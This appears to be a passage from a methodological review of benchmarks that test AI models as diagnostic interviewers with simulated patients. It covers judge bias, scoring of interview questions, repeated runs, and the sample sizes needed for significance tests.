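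Results from DIPSY hint that a judge may favor models from its own developer. Its researchers ran every interview under two settings, each with a single model as both patient and judge. With GPT-5.6 Terra in those roles, GPT-5.4 scored 73.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 71.1%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 73.6% and GPT-5.4 scored 69.6%. GPT-5.4 was the only one of the five doctor models to score lower in the Gemini setting. The differences are small enough to be chance, and the patient changed along with the judge, so these results are a reason to test for favoritism but don't establish it. Tang and colleagues used five judges that weren't among the tested models, dropped the highest and lowest score on each item, and averaged the other three.

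### Scoring the interview itself

A correct diagnosis can follow a good interview or a lucky guess, so several benchmarks also score the questions. They define a good question differently. Suppose a patient with a tension-type headache says "no" when the doctor model asks about jaw pain. The question was sensible because a "yes" would have raised suspicion of giant cell arteritis.

| Score | What earns credit | Effect of the jaw question |
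|---|---|---|
| Symptom score in MTDiag (Chouayfati and colleagues) | asking about symptoms of the disease | lowers the score |
| MedDialogRubrics (Gong and colleagues) | asking the questions on an expert-approved list | raises it if the question is on the list |
| Positive hit rate in ClinDEF (Tang and colleagues) | getting "yes" answers | lowers the score |
| Question score in *DIPSY* | separating the diagnoses the model is considering | raises it if the model is considering arteritis |

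DIPSY covers only psychiatric disorders, so the last row applies its rule to a different field.

Chouayfati and colleagues adapted their symptom score from MDDial. If a model asks n questions and an ideal interview has g, the score is

S = (C / n) × Σ w(s), with C = min(n, g) / max(n, g),

where w(s) is the weight of a symptom that belongs to the disease and zero for any other. Suppose the patient has arteritis, g is 8 and every relevant symptom has a weight of 1. A model that asks four questions about arteritis and stops has C = 0.5 and scores 0.5. Another asks the same four and then four more to rule out migraine, meningitis and a bleed. It has C = 1 but only four relevant questions out of eight, so it also scores 0.5. The careful interview earns nothing for considering alternatives.

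The weights are also flawed because they depend only on how often the disease causes the symptom, not on how often other diseases cause it. In the earlier example, rash and tiredness would get the same weight, although asking about rash gave about 80 times as much information. Chouayfati and colleagues also propose flagging models that ask only about one wrong disease or commit to a diagnosis before asking about enough symptoms. They have not yet compared models on any of these scores.

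Gong and colleagues wrote a separate list of questions for each patient, with more than 60,000 items for 5,200 patients. A language model proposed the items from medical guidelines, and an item stayed if at least two of three experts voted for it. The score is the share of the list that the tested model asked about, weighted by importance. It handles red flags better than the other scores, but a model can score well by reciting a standard questionnaire and ignoring the answers, and still get the diagnosis wrong. The experts voted on and reworded the proposed items, so the list could easily lack an essential question that the language model did not propose.

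Grading against such a list is also harder than grading a diagnosis. Gong and colleagues took the majority vote of three judge models and compared it with clinicians' judgments. The F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses and is 100% for perfect agreement, was 75 to 79%. Small differences between models' scores on such a list are therefore hard to interpret.

The positive hit rate in ClinDEF is the share of findings that are positive. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest, 71.1%. Raising it is easy but pointless, since a nearly useless question about tiredness gets far more "yes" answers than one about a rash. A model would also raise its hit rate by never checking for dangerous diseases it considered unlikely.

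Tang and colleagues also have judge models grade each interview out of 100 on seven items, including the history, the reasons for ordering tests, and the list of alternative diagnoses. The final diagnosis counts for 30 points. GPT-5-mini came second of 15 models on this score but seventh on accuracy, so the score measures more than accuracy. (The paper's main table assigns some totals to the wrong models, but the detailed scores add up.) Ten points are for acknowledging uncertainty, and no model averaged more than 4 on this item. Tang and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence, but their prompt also required the diagnosis to be a single, specific disease name, so models may have lost some of these points by following instructions.

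DIPSY's scores follow the model's reasoning most closely. After each turn, the doctor model lists the disorders it still considers possible. A program lists the disorders that the patient's answers have not ruled out, then divides the number of disorders on both lists by the number on at least one. The score falls when a model drops a plausible disorder too soon, as most of the tested models tended to do.

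The question score uses the model's own list of candidate diagnoses, so a model with the wrong candidates can get full credit for telling them apart. In the headache interview, asking whether the pain throbs would count as useful for a model considering only migraine and tension-type headache. The evidence score has a similar gap, because it measures how much of the evidence collected in the interview matches what the model's own diagnosis requires. Llama 3.3 70B gave a wrong diagnosis that counted as well supported in 30% of interviews, and Qwen3 235B did so in 19%.

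Two psychiatrists rated 397 of the candidate lists and 351 of the questions. Their ratings correlated with the scores at only 0.43 for the lists and 0.46 for the questions. The psychiatrists agreed with each other well enough that a perfect scoring method could have reached a correlation of about 0.9, so the scores capture only part of what they valued.

None of these scores is a good basis for ranking models yet, though they can help explain why a model failed. A simpler way to measure questioning is to give every model's transcripts to one fixed model and count its correct diagnoses, as Liao, Meng and colleagues did in 2023. This credits any question that helps, whether or not an expert listed it. The fixed model should read only the questions and answers, because the interviewer's other comments could reveal which diagnosis it favored.

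### Running each interview more than once

Running each case only once can't distinguish a model that always solves the same 70% of cases from one that has a 70% chance of solving each case.

| Result over five runs | Steady model (% of cases) | Erratic model (% of cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Right every time | 70 | 17 |
| Right at least three times | 70 | 84 |
| Right at least once | 70 | 99.8 |

The 17% is 0.7 to the fifth power. With a majority vote over five interviews, the erratic model would be the better one, at 84%, but few patients would repeat the same interview five times. Running only the final diagnosis five times from one transcript is practical, but the transcript would still lack answers to questions the model didn't ask.

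Real models fall between these two, and two runs per case are enough to show where. If p is a model's chance of solving a given case, the share of cases it gets right both times is the average of p². This share is 70% for the steady model and 49% for the erratic one.

Repeated runs are a poor substitute for more cases when the aim is to measure accuracy. With N cases and k runs of each, the variance of the measured accuracy is

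(B + W / k) / N,

where B is the variance of p between cases and W is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness within a case. At 70% accuracy, B + W is always 0.21. If the two are equal, five runs of every case lower the variance by 40%, while spending the same interviews on five times as many cases would lower it by 80%. A builder could therefore run every case once and repeat a random subset of a few hundred to measure consistency.

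To measure a model's consistency, a benchmark has to run it repeatedly on the same patients. Tang and colleagues ran each model five times and generated five sets of 300 patients. If each run used a different set, the variation between runs reflects differences between the patients as well as the model's own inconsistency.

### How many cases a comparison needs

*McNemar's test* compares two models, or two conditions, on the same cases. Like the formula for the interview loss, it uses only b and c, the numbers of cases that only the first and only the second gets right. If the two are equally good, each of these b + c cases is like a coin toss, and the test asks how often fair tosses would be at least as lopsided. For large samples, the difference is significant at the 5% level if

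(b − c)² / (b + c) > 3.84.

Suppose two conditions disagree on 20% of cases and one is truly 5 points better. With 200 cases, the expected split is 25 to 15, which gives 100/40 = 2.5, short of the threshold. With 625 cases it is about 78 to 47, which gives 7.7. To find the number of cases in advance, let d be the share on which the conditions disagree and δ the true difference. An 80% chance of detecting the difference requires

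N = (1.96√d + 0.84√(d − δ²))² / δ²

cases. For d = 0.20 and δ = 0.05, this is about 625. Testing the two conditions on separate sets of patients would take about 1,250 in each set, at accuracies of 70% and 75%.

Testing an inconsistent model takes more cases because its results vary between runs. Two runs of the erratic model differ on 42% of cases. If two conditions differed that often, detecting a 5-point difference between them would take about 1,300 cases.

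A benchmark of about 100 cases therefore can't rank models that are close together. If the true difference between two models is 5 points, and exactly one of them is right on 20 of the 100 cases, the test has roughly a one in five chance of detecting the difference. The result is significant only if those 20 cases split at least 15 to 5, a difference of 10 points, so any significant result in the right direction would be at least double the true difference. The true difference would have to be about 12 points or more for an 80% chance of detection.

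That is enough for the largest effects in this field. Luo and colleagues had 85 cases and calculated that their tests had more than 86% power for all five models. That is plausible for fabricating patients, who lowered accuracy by 19 to 31 points, but not for smaller effects. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 9.4 points when patients withheld facts, and the loss wasn't significant. If the true loss is 10 points and the model's correctness differs between the two conditions in 20% of cases, 85 cases give only about an even chance of detecting it. The other behaviors may therefore also lower accuracy, even though only fabrication had a significant effect on all five models.

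Testing many versions of a patient raises the risk of false positives. Luo and colleagues compared 16 altered patients with the cooperative one for each of five models, making 80 comparisons. If none of the alterations had an effect, about four comparisons would still look significant at the 5% level. They describe no correction for multiple comparisons, whereas Ravenda and colleagues adjusted their tests.

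Running more interviews doesn't make up for having too few cases. The 7,225 interviews in MedDialBench come from 85 cases, and the 345 patients in DIPSY come from 115 clinical profiles, each given three personal backgrounds. Versions of the same case tend to be easy or hard together, so the calculation should use the number of separate cases.

### What a benchmark report should state

- The source and publication dates of the cases, and how many each filter removed.
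- Exactly what the full-case prompt contains.
- The simulated patient's instructions, including its reply to questions outside the script, and how often it broke them.
- The turn limit, what happens when a model reaches it, and how often each model did.
- Exactly correct and partly correct diagnoses, separately, in both conditions.
- Which model judged the diagnoses, whether it also competed, and how often it disagreed with clinicians.
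- How well any process score agrees with clinicians' ratings, with an example of a good interview that it marks down.
- The number of runs per case, and the share of cases that each model got right every time.
- The number of separate cases and, for each comparison, the counts b and c.
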